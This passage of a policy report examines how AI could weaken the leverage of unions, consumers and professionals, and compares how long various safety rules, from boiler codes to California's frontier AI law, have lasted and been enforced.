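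Union dues come out of wages, so workers' share of national income also matters. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy with $30 trillion of income, each percentage point that moves from wages to profits is $300 billion a year, which leaves unions and small donors with less to draw on and companies and their owners with more.

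AI probably explains only part of this. The labor share had been falling since about 2000, and economists also blame foreign competition, the growth of a few very profitable companies and the decline of unions. Agnolin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that computers reduced the US labor share partly by weakening unions. If so, lower wages and weaker unions can reinforce each other. But pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If national income grows by 10 percent while the labor share falls from 51 to 49 percent, workers' total income rises by almost 6 percent.

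### What AI has done to jobs so far

If companies were replacing many workers with AI, output per hour of work would rise sharply. In American businesses outside farming, it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. So AI had probably not yet replaced a large part of the American workforce, though a national average could hide big job losses in a few occupations.

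AI may have affected young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies could explain some of the decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, so they don't measure how those agents affect jobs.

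A fall in hiring could matter more to unions than layoffs. Layoffs make the news and give a union something to fight, but a union may not notice that a company has stopped recruiting graduates until it has trouble replacing members who retire.

### Consumers and professionals

Consumers have leverage over companies because they can stop buying. If a larger share of income goes to people who own companies, businesses will have more reason to please those owners and less to please everyone else. AI developers also sell much of their output to other companies, which makes a consumer boycott even harder. But the campaigns for safer cars and chatbots relied mostly on legislators, courts and publicity and did not depend on boycotts, so a loss of spending power would hurt them less than it would hurt a campaign for lower prices.

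Free advice from AI may reduce the income of consumer groups. Consumers Union relied on selling its magazine, but someone who can ask a chatbot which refrigerator to buy has less reason to subscribe. Professional societies that sell journals and training could lose income in the same way. Both kinds of group use this income to pay staff, so losing it could make them less effective even if their arguments about safety remained as persuasive as before.

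Professionals also have leverage because they know things that other people don't. A miner can now spend a few minutes with an AI model and learn much of what doctors had to explain about coal dust in 1969. Campaigns can therefore get expertise much more easily and depend less on experts. Companies benefit too, because they can ask AI for a second opinion if their own engineers object to a design.

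Whether AI weakens a profession's bargaining power depends partly on whether the profession's authority comes from knowledge or from law. Even if AI could check the design of a bridge better than any engineer, a company would still need a licensed engineer's seal as long as the law required one. AI researchers have no such legal protection. But a license may not protect a profession for long if clients see it as an expensive formality and ask legislators to remove the requirement.

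### Surveillance and cheaper organizing

American employers already work hard to stop unions. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this opposition a key reason why so few workers get a union contract even though unions are popular, and examines how digital technology aids it. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Amazon's grocery chain, Whole Foods, scored its stores by their risk of unionizing. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover and the distance to the nearest union office.

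AI makes this kind of monitoring much easier. A manager doesn't have time to read thousands of workplace messages, but an AI model can read them all and list the people who complain most or seem to influence others. The company can then move those people to different shifts before they talk to many colleagues. American labor law generally forbids employers to spy on union organizing, but workers can't challenge monitoring they don't know about. This is presumably why the AFL-CIO wants a ban on using AI to detect organizing.

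Workers can use AI too. A small union could use it to translate leaflets into ten languages, compare hundreds of contracts or prepare comments on a proposed regulation. The union could also search federal data for mines that exceed the silica limit, as news organizations did. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a "digital clubhouse", an online space where scattered workers can get advice and elect representatives out of their employer's sight. It also reports that union contracts with limits on AI have spread beyond Hollywood, and that some require journalists to oversee work done with AI.

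Lawsuits could also become cheaper. A law firm will turn down a case that would cost $500,000 to prepare and bring an expected fee of $400,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200,000, the firm has a good reason to take the case, and a family that could never have afforded a lawyer can sue. Some of this gain will disappear because companies can use AI to file more motions and produce more documents. But big companies could already afford excellent lawyers, so the weaker side should benefit more from cheap legal help, at least until the courts have more cases than they can handle.

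Cheaper organizing doesn't solve Olson's problem, though. If AI cut the cost of the imaginary $5 million safety campaign to $500,000, each victim's share would fall from 50 cents to 5 cents, and still nobody would have a reason to pay. But one foundation, or one determined person like Ralph Nader, could then afford the whole campaign. AI is therefore likely to help policy entrepreneurs more than mass organizations.

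AI may also make some kinds of participation less useful. If a legislator gets 10,000 different letters about a bill, they are some evidence that people care about it, but very little if one person can produce them all in an afternoon. Legislators may then pay more attention to things that are hard to fake, such as a crowded meeting, a strike or a lost election. That would favor groups with real members in their districts.

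### If governments no longer need people to work

So far I have treated AI as one more pressure on organized groups.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, gives the most pessimistic account of what AI could do to people's bargaining power. It argues that people in general, not just union members, could lose their influence over society even if no AI system rebels and no dictator seizes power.

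Their argument starts from why governments and companies serve people at all. They do so partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A government depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, leave the country or refuse to obey orders. Companies need people as workers and customers.

Suppose that AI gradually becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't, so even sympathetic employers have little choice but to replace their workers. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. It can also run its offices, and eventually its police and army, with few human staff. The government then loses much less by ignoring citizens, even if they still have all their legal rights.

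The changes reinforce each other. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying for rules that favor further automation, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment can influence what voters want. Each step may look sensible because the AI does the job better. By the time people want to undo these changes, they may have too little power to do so.

Oil states are a partial comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one, putting much of the money into a public fund. Strong institutions can therefore survive a large source of income that needs few workers, at least if they exist before the money arrives. Norway still needed its citizens to teach, nurse and fight, though, so it never faced the full problem that Kulveit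 and colleagues describe.

The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. In late 2026 employees still earned about half of American national income, and a general strike would stop the economy within days. It is easier to accept that a government might listen to its citizens less if it needed them less, even if it still needed them, and that people could lose influence over one industry at a time.

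### Votes, courts, shares and computing power

People have some kinds of power that don't depend on having a job, and the most important is the vote. American politicians are afraid to cut retired people's pensions, which is strong evidence that governments also heed people whose labor they don't need. But retired people can point to decades of contributions, and most working people expect to be old themselves. A large population that had never worked might get less sympathy.

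People also get more from their votes when they belong to organizations. Agnolin and colleagues cite research showing that union members know more about politics and that unions increase turnout. If Balcázar is right, American legislators became slightly less responsive to unions where robots spread, although nobody had lost the right to vote. The industry could make this worse by using its money to punish legislators who support AI rules. Still, voters turned against data centers in November 2026, so they can oppose a rich industry when they understand how it will harm them.

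Courts may depend even less on labor, since a single family can sue a company whether or not anyone in it has a job. But legislators decide what people can sue for, and a court needs the rest of the government to enforce its rulings. American courts also often base part of the compensation for a death on the wages the victim would have earned. If AI lowered expected wages, a company could owe less for causing a death unless legislators changed the rules.

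Owning stock would address the fall in labor's share of income more directly, because people who lost wages could receive profits instead. At present it would help few of them, because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned stock, by Federal Reserve estimates. If AI companies paid households $1 trillion in dividends, the other 90 percent would get about $100 billion. A public fund that owned shares for everyone could spread the money more evenly.

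Shares give people influence as well as income, but usually one vote per share rather than one per person. Union pension funds have used their votes to press companies on safety and pay, and a public fund could do the same with AI developers. But some technology companies give their founders extra votes, which can leave other shareholders with almost no influence. The government could also limit the independence of a fund it ran, and officials might prefer large dividends to slower, safer development.

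Another idea is to give people computing power instead of money. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. If AI did most of the work, people would then have a share in what had replaced their labor. They could use or sell it to run a business, pay for a lawsuit or help a safety campaign.

Whether owning a share of a data center would give people leverage depends on who controls the machines. Workers can refuse to work, and it is hard to force millions of them to work well. A share of a data center is an entry in a database, and the company that runs the building can switch it off. If people had a legally enforceable right to their share, they could in principle withhold it together, much as workers withhold their labor. But many would sell their shares because they needed the money,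 and each would gain little by holding out alone, so they would need something much like a union to organize the refusal.

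## What the cases share, where they differ, and which rules last

The table compares how eight groups pressed for safety rules.

| Rule | Who pushed | Main resource | Leverage | Allies | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | Engineers | Technical expertise | Little of their own; states could enforce the code and insurers could cancel cover | Insurers, manufacturers, state inspectors | Factory explosion, 1905 |
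| Coal mine law | Miners | Numbers and solidarity | Strikes | Physicians, a few members of Congress | Mine explosion, 1968 |
| Workplace law | Union staff | Paid lobbyists | Members' votes | Environmental and consumer groups | No single event; both parties wanted workers' votes |
| Car safety law | Ralph Nader and crash researchers | Expertise and publicity | Bad press for opponents | Senators, reporters, later insurers | GM's investigation of Nader, 1966 |
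| Hollywood AI terms | Writers and actors | Members who were hard to replace | Strikes | The public | Release of ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Chatbot laws | Bereaved parents | Testimony and sympathy | Lawsuits, a possible ballot measure | Trial lawyers, children's groups, attorneys general | Deaths of teenagers |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | AI company staff | Expertise | Threats to quit | State legislators | Disputes over secrecy at OpenAI, 2024 |
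| Frontier AI laws | Small AI safety groups | Expertise and donations | Very little | Scientists, actors, Anthropic | No single event |

The rules have fared very differently since then.

| Rule | In law | Enforcement | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | At least partly in force in 49 states | Strong; states and insurers share it | Regular, though some states lag |
| Coal mine law | In force | Frequent inspections, weaker on dust | Silica limit decades old; its replacement never took effect in coal mines |
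| Workplace law | In force | Thin; relies heavily on complaints | Slow; Congress canceled the ergonomics rule |
| Car safety law | In force | Strong on recalls | Stalled from the mid-1970s, faster since 2000 |
| Hollywood AI terms | In contracts until 2030 | Arbitration | At each new contract |
| Chatbot laws | In force or due to start in California and New York | Just beginning | California added a stricter law within a year |
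| Protection for AI whistleblowers | In force in California | Largely untested | None yet |
| Frontier AI laws | In force in California; New York's starts in January 2027 | Small fines, little record | None yet |

The last four rows offer little evidence about how long rules last, because the oldest of those rules dates from 2023. The table also leaves out most failures. Every group in it won something, and the consumer agency that Congress rejected in 1978 has no row of its own.

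### Allies, disasters and industry

No group won a rule alone. The Hollywood writers came closest because they could stop production themselves, but they also had public support and employers who wanted to protect their own copyrights. AI company staff have won the least, even though few others understand the models as well. Groups with many members mostly needed someone to turn their pressure into legal text, as congressional staff did for the miners. Groups with expertise needed someone who could make companies obey. States and insurers did this for the engineers, and the Senate did it for Nader.

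Only the boiler code and the coal law followed a single disaster, and the frontier AI laws passed before any AI catastrophe. Nor is a disaster enough to win strong rules, since the laws that followed earlier and deadlier mine explosions were weak.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the adoption of AI rules, with AI agents playing politicians and other interested parties. When the simulation placed a vetoed bill on frontier AI one week after a catastrophic AI attack, the bill's estimated chance of adoption rose to 82 percent. Measures generally passed when the public was paying attention and the cost to industry was low. SB 53 fits that description much better than the vetoed SB 1047 does. But simulated politicians are weak evidence about real ones, and the simulation covers only whether a rule passes, not how much of it remains ten years later.

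Companies supported a rule when it cost them less than the alternative. Boiler manufacturers preferred a single code to a different one in each state, and automakers lobbied for seat belt laws in the hope of avoiding airbags. The leading AI developers had already published their own safety frameworks when they accepted SB 53. Companies fought hardest against rules that would change how they ran production, such as the limits on dust. So a group that wants industry support may have to settle for a rule that requires little more than the better companies already do.

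### Research on why laws survive

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied six major reforms in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as a difficult kind, meant to benefit the general public and with no powerful interest groups behind them. Kelman had led one of the six, an overhaul of how the federal government buys goods. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik explained that some reforms last because they create groups with a stake in keeping them, lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents.

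Airline deregulation did all three. After 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes around large hubs, new low-fare carriers entered the market, and Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that could have brought the old system back. By contrast, a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health program for older Americans, made many older people pay for benefits they didn't want, and Congress repealed most of it the next year after they protested. *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, gives this as Patashnik's example of a reform that collapsed.

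A law can also remain in force but lose important provisions. Scheffler (2024) found that Congress or the courts had repealed or cut back several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some of them before they took effect.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik, they found that a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially during its first decade, and a 1 percent chance of ending outright. At 4.5 percent a year, 37 percent of programs would have ended or changed substantially after ten years. About 15 percent ended within 20 years, and programs that survived the first decade were much safer afterwards.

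Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found much the same for laws. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years. The two also classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals passed less often than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals. Repeals succeeded mainly when a united party had just won Congress after a long time out of power. They found little evidence that Congress repealed laws because they worked badly.

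Part of Ragusa's explanation doesn't apply to safety rules. Repealing a benefit program takes a lot from a limited group, such as pensioners, and gives each taxpayer a little. Repealing a safety rule usually gives a lot to a few companies and takes a little protection from everyone else. Statistics based on all federal programs may therefore make safety rules look more secure than they are. Workplace rules are an exception, because they protect a known group.

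Other studies count amendments instead of repeals. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, followed significant federal laws and found that those made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Their later project, described on Grantome, found that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government, when no single party controls the presidency and both houses. Yet Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws with support from both parties were less likely to be repealed. Both results could be right, because a compromise leaves each party with something to change but gives neither a strong reason to abolish the whole law.

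The older cases fit this research only loosely. The coal and workplace laws passed under divided government, and the car law did not. Congress rewrote the coal law in 1977, as Maltzman and Shipan would predict. But it had already made major changes to the car law by 1974, and it has hardly touched the workplace law apart from raising fines in 1990. Three laws are too few to refute a statistical tendency, but they show why amendments are a poor measure of whether a safety rule is doing well. The changes of 1974 and 1977 strengthened the rules, while the workplace law has weakened partly because Congress left it alone.

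The longest-running evidence comes from referendums. Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter*, tracked more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of the rejected ones. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the difference is probably an effect of the vote itself. He thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them, and he found no evidence that policies build their own support over time.

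Patashnik chose reforms that powerful groups wanted to undo, while many state policies have no organized enemies after the vote, so his findings don't necessarily contradict Freitas-Groff's. In Freitas-Groff's data, policies lasted less well if they had more news coverage before the vote or directly affected more people. He also measured whether a policy was in place, not whether anyone enforced it, so his work is the better guide to whether a law stays on the books, and Patashnik's to whether it still has any effect. Freitas-Groff found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, as SB 1047 did in California.

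### Three explanations of durability

The coal and workplace laws are still in force even though unions have shrunk greatly since 1970, so rules can outlast the strength of the groups that won them. Strong unions were also not enough to get the silica limit lowered in the 1970s. The effect of union decline is easier to see in enforcement, because workplaces that narrowly vote for a union get more inspections than those that narrowly vote against one. When the group that won a rule weakens, complaints and inspections therefore probably fall long before any repeal, and hardly any voters would notice the drop.

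New defenders explain more of the differences. The boiler code has the most, including insurers, certified inspectors, manufacturers who want a single market and an engineering society that sells the code. It also has the best record of enforcement and updating. Car insurers took the airbag dispute to the Supreme Court when the consumer movement was in decline. The miners had no rich company on their side when the government stopped defending the silica rule.

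But the boiler code may have attracted so many defenders because it was cheap and clearly useful, in which case they were partly a result of its success. Defenders also protect the parts of a rule that they profit from, and commitment to the code did not stop one company from using its seat on a code committee against a competitor.

A rule might instead last because it costs too little for anyone to bother attacking. The ergonomics rule would have cost employers billions of dollars a year, and Congress canceled it within months. SB 53 costs the leading AI developers very little, and they have mostly left it alone. But the workplace law has survived for half a century despite imposing large costs. Even a cheap rule can fail if it annoys voters, as when Congress banned the seat belt interlock because drivers hated it.

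The cost of complying also matters most before companies have paid it. The Reagan administration repealed the requirement for airbags or automatic belts before it took effect, and a court froze the silica deadlines three days before coal mines had to comply. European legislators postponed most rules for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027. In each case companies still had most of the expense ahead of them, so they had a lot to gain from a delay. This is the reverse of Patashnik's point about investments that are hard to undo.

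*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) argues that a protection's legal form decides how long it lasts, with statutes slow to pass but durable and administrative orders quick to issue but easy to revoke. President Biden's AI order supports this, since his successor revoked it in a day. The European delay fits less well, because those rules were already in a statute. New York's RAISE Act could also be delayed before it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most developers it covers already publish frameworks under California's law, so they would gain less from a delay.

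Many laws seem to stay on the books simply because they cost little and the public rarely thinks about them. Enforcing and updating a law takes someone who benefits from its being enforced and updated, though not necessarily the group that won it.

### Why a computing threshold ages quickly

A law can lose its effect when circumstances change and nobody updates it, which *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) calls drift. One of the paper's examples is a regulator whose inspectors don't keep up with the growth in what it regulates, which has happened at OSHA. People who dislike a popular rule have good reason to prefer drift to repeal, because blocking an update is easier than passing a bill and voters are less likely to learn who did it.

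The frontier laws are unusually exposed to drift because they apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of this improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, then even at the slowest rate an equally dangerous one would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, a twenty-seventh as many.

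A developer can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem. The European Union's threshold and the one in Biden's order count only the computing power used in training (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if its developer used 10,000 times as much computing power to run it.

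A fixed threshold may miss a few dangerous models, and over time it could cover dozens of ordinary ones. In April 2025 only two public models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Covering that many would give more companies a reason to oppose the law. California's revenue requirement reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers from the main duties.

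The law's rules on dangerous capabilities should age best, because help with building a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a model that was cheap to train. Developers' frameworks must describe what precautions they will take when a model passes a dangerous capability threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But developers set those thresholds and run most of the tests themselves, so these rules depend more on the companies' honesty than any other part of the law does.

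### Three futures for work

How well these rules last will also depend on how much leverage people keep, which depends partly on what AI does to jobs. Nobody knows what that effect will be, so what follows is closer to informed guesswork than the evidence on older laws is.

If AI mainly assists workers, then unions, professionals and AI researchers would keep most of their leverage, and a few specialists could become even harder to replace. Rules that rely on workers to report hazards, accompany inspectors or refuse dangerous tasks could last about as well as the workplace law has. Strengthening whistleblower protection, and perhaps giving AI researchers a professional body, would also be worthwhile because companies would still need those researchers. But people who like their AI tools may not want limits on the next model, and Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the obstacles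 to restraint that would be difficult to reverse.

If AI displaces some groups but not others, the politics could be much angrier. Displaced workers would lose the power to strike, but they would keep their votes, and their organizations might have money for several more years. Some would be lawyers, teachers and health workers, who are among the best-organized groups in American politics. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such groups would lobby any central AI regulator for rules that protect their own business, such as requiring a licensed professional to review whatever an AI produces.

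They probably would, but the same groups might be such a regulator's only rich defenders, much like Yandle's bootleggers. Rules that protect particular jobs would start with passionate support but lose it as the occupation shrank. A safety rule would be more likely to last if its supporters passed it while they were still strong and gave lasting institutions, such as insurers or attorneys general, a reason to defend it. Workers that AI couldn't yet replace, such as electricians, would keep their leverage but might use it to get more data centers built.

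If AI replaced most labor, strikes and threats to quit would achieve very little, but people would still have votes, courts and whatever property they owned. Many safety laws might remain law because nobody had a reason to repeal them, but their enforcement would depend on officials whose budgets came largely from taxes on AI companies. Barnett classes the influence of AI companies as reversible. That seems optimistic in this case, since voters might have to risk their own income to restrain the companies.

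The rules most likely to last would then be those that powerful actors wanted for their own reasons. A developer might accept a limit if its rivals had to obey it too, and a government might insist on controls because it feared losing power to a company or another country. Such rules might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not necessarily protect workers, consumers or children.

In late 2026 the economy looks most like the first of these futures, though hiring for entry-level jobs shows some signs of the second. A law passed now could have to last through all three.

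Public opinion might help as long as elections matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, concludes that rules that put public safety first and rely on government authority are more likely to be politically sustainable than self-regulation. Patashnik, however, thinks opinion at the time a law passes is a poor guide to how long it will last, and that organized groups usually matter more. He also observes that it is hard to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Rules against AI catastrophe have the same problem.

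### Rules that need less outside pressure

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) argues that policy analysts should ask whether a proposal will create supporters after it passes. For AI safety policy, it also makes sense to ask how well a rule would work if few supporters appeared. Four features could help a rule work in that case.

A regulator could charge fees so that it doesn't rely on legislators' continued interest. States do this with boiler inspections. If the ten largest AI developers each paid $20 million a year, the regulator would have $200 million for staff and testing. But it would then depend on the companies it supervises. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, and because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, the industry gets a regular chance to negotiate over how the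 agency works. AI companies would have less influence if the fee were permanent and they owed it whether or not their models passed the regulator's tests, but a president could still appoint someone who didn't want to enforce the law.

Mandatory insurance would give a profitable industry a reason to inspect AI developers, and perhaps to lobby for better rules. Insurance worked well for boilers, but boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what went wrong, and one explosion could not bankrupt the whole industry. It might work less well for an AI catastrophe, because insurers would have almost no past losses to study and could never pay the full cost. An insurer whose policy covers up to $1 billion would lose the same amount whether a catastrophe cost $1 billion or $10 trillion, so, like a developer facing lawsuits, it would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Insurance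 is more promising for frequent, limited incidents such as hacking by AI agents.

Legislators could also let outside groups sue. Groups could sue companies that break the rules, which would help when an attorney general is short of staff or reluctant to act, or sue the regulator when it refuses to do its job. Consumer groups sued the regulator and overturned a weak rule on tire pressure in 2003, but the miners' unions could not join the case over the silica rule.

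But companies can sue too, and they used lawsuits to block many of the early car safety standards. Federal courts also generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which someone who faces a small added risk of a pandemic may not be able to do. A right to demand a document that the law requires, such as an overdue audit, would be easier to use than a right to challenge the risk itself.

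Scheduled revision addresses drift most directly. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make the changes. The European Commission can change its computing threshold itself. Galvin and Hacker mention automatic updates, such as linking a benefit to inflation. Linking the computing threshold to progress in AI would be harder, because measures of that progress are much less precise than measures of inflation.

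Each revision also gives opponents a date to prepare for. Patashnik advised Democrats in 2021 to put expiration dates only on programs that would quickly attract strong defenders, and to make programs with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. By that reasoning, the basic duties in a frontier AI law should never expire, and only the technical details should come up for revision. The law could also lower the threshold by a set amount if the legislature misses a revision deadline. The companies, which can afford lobbyists, would then have to find the votes to stop it.
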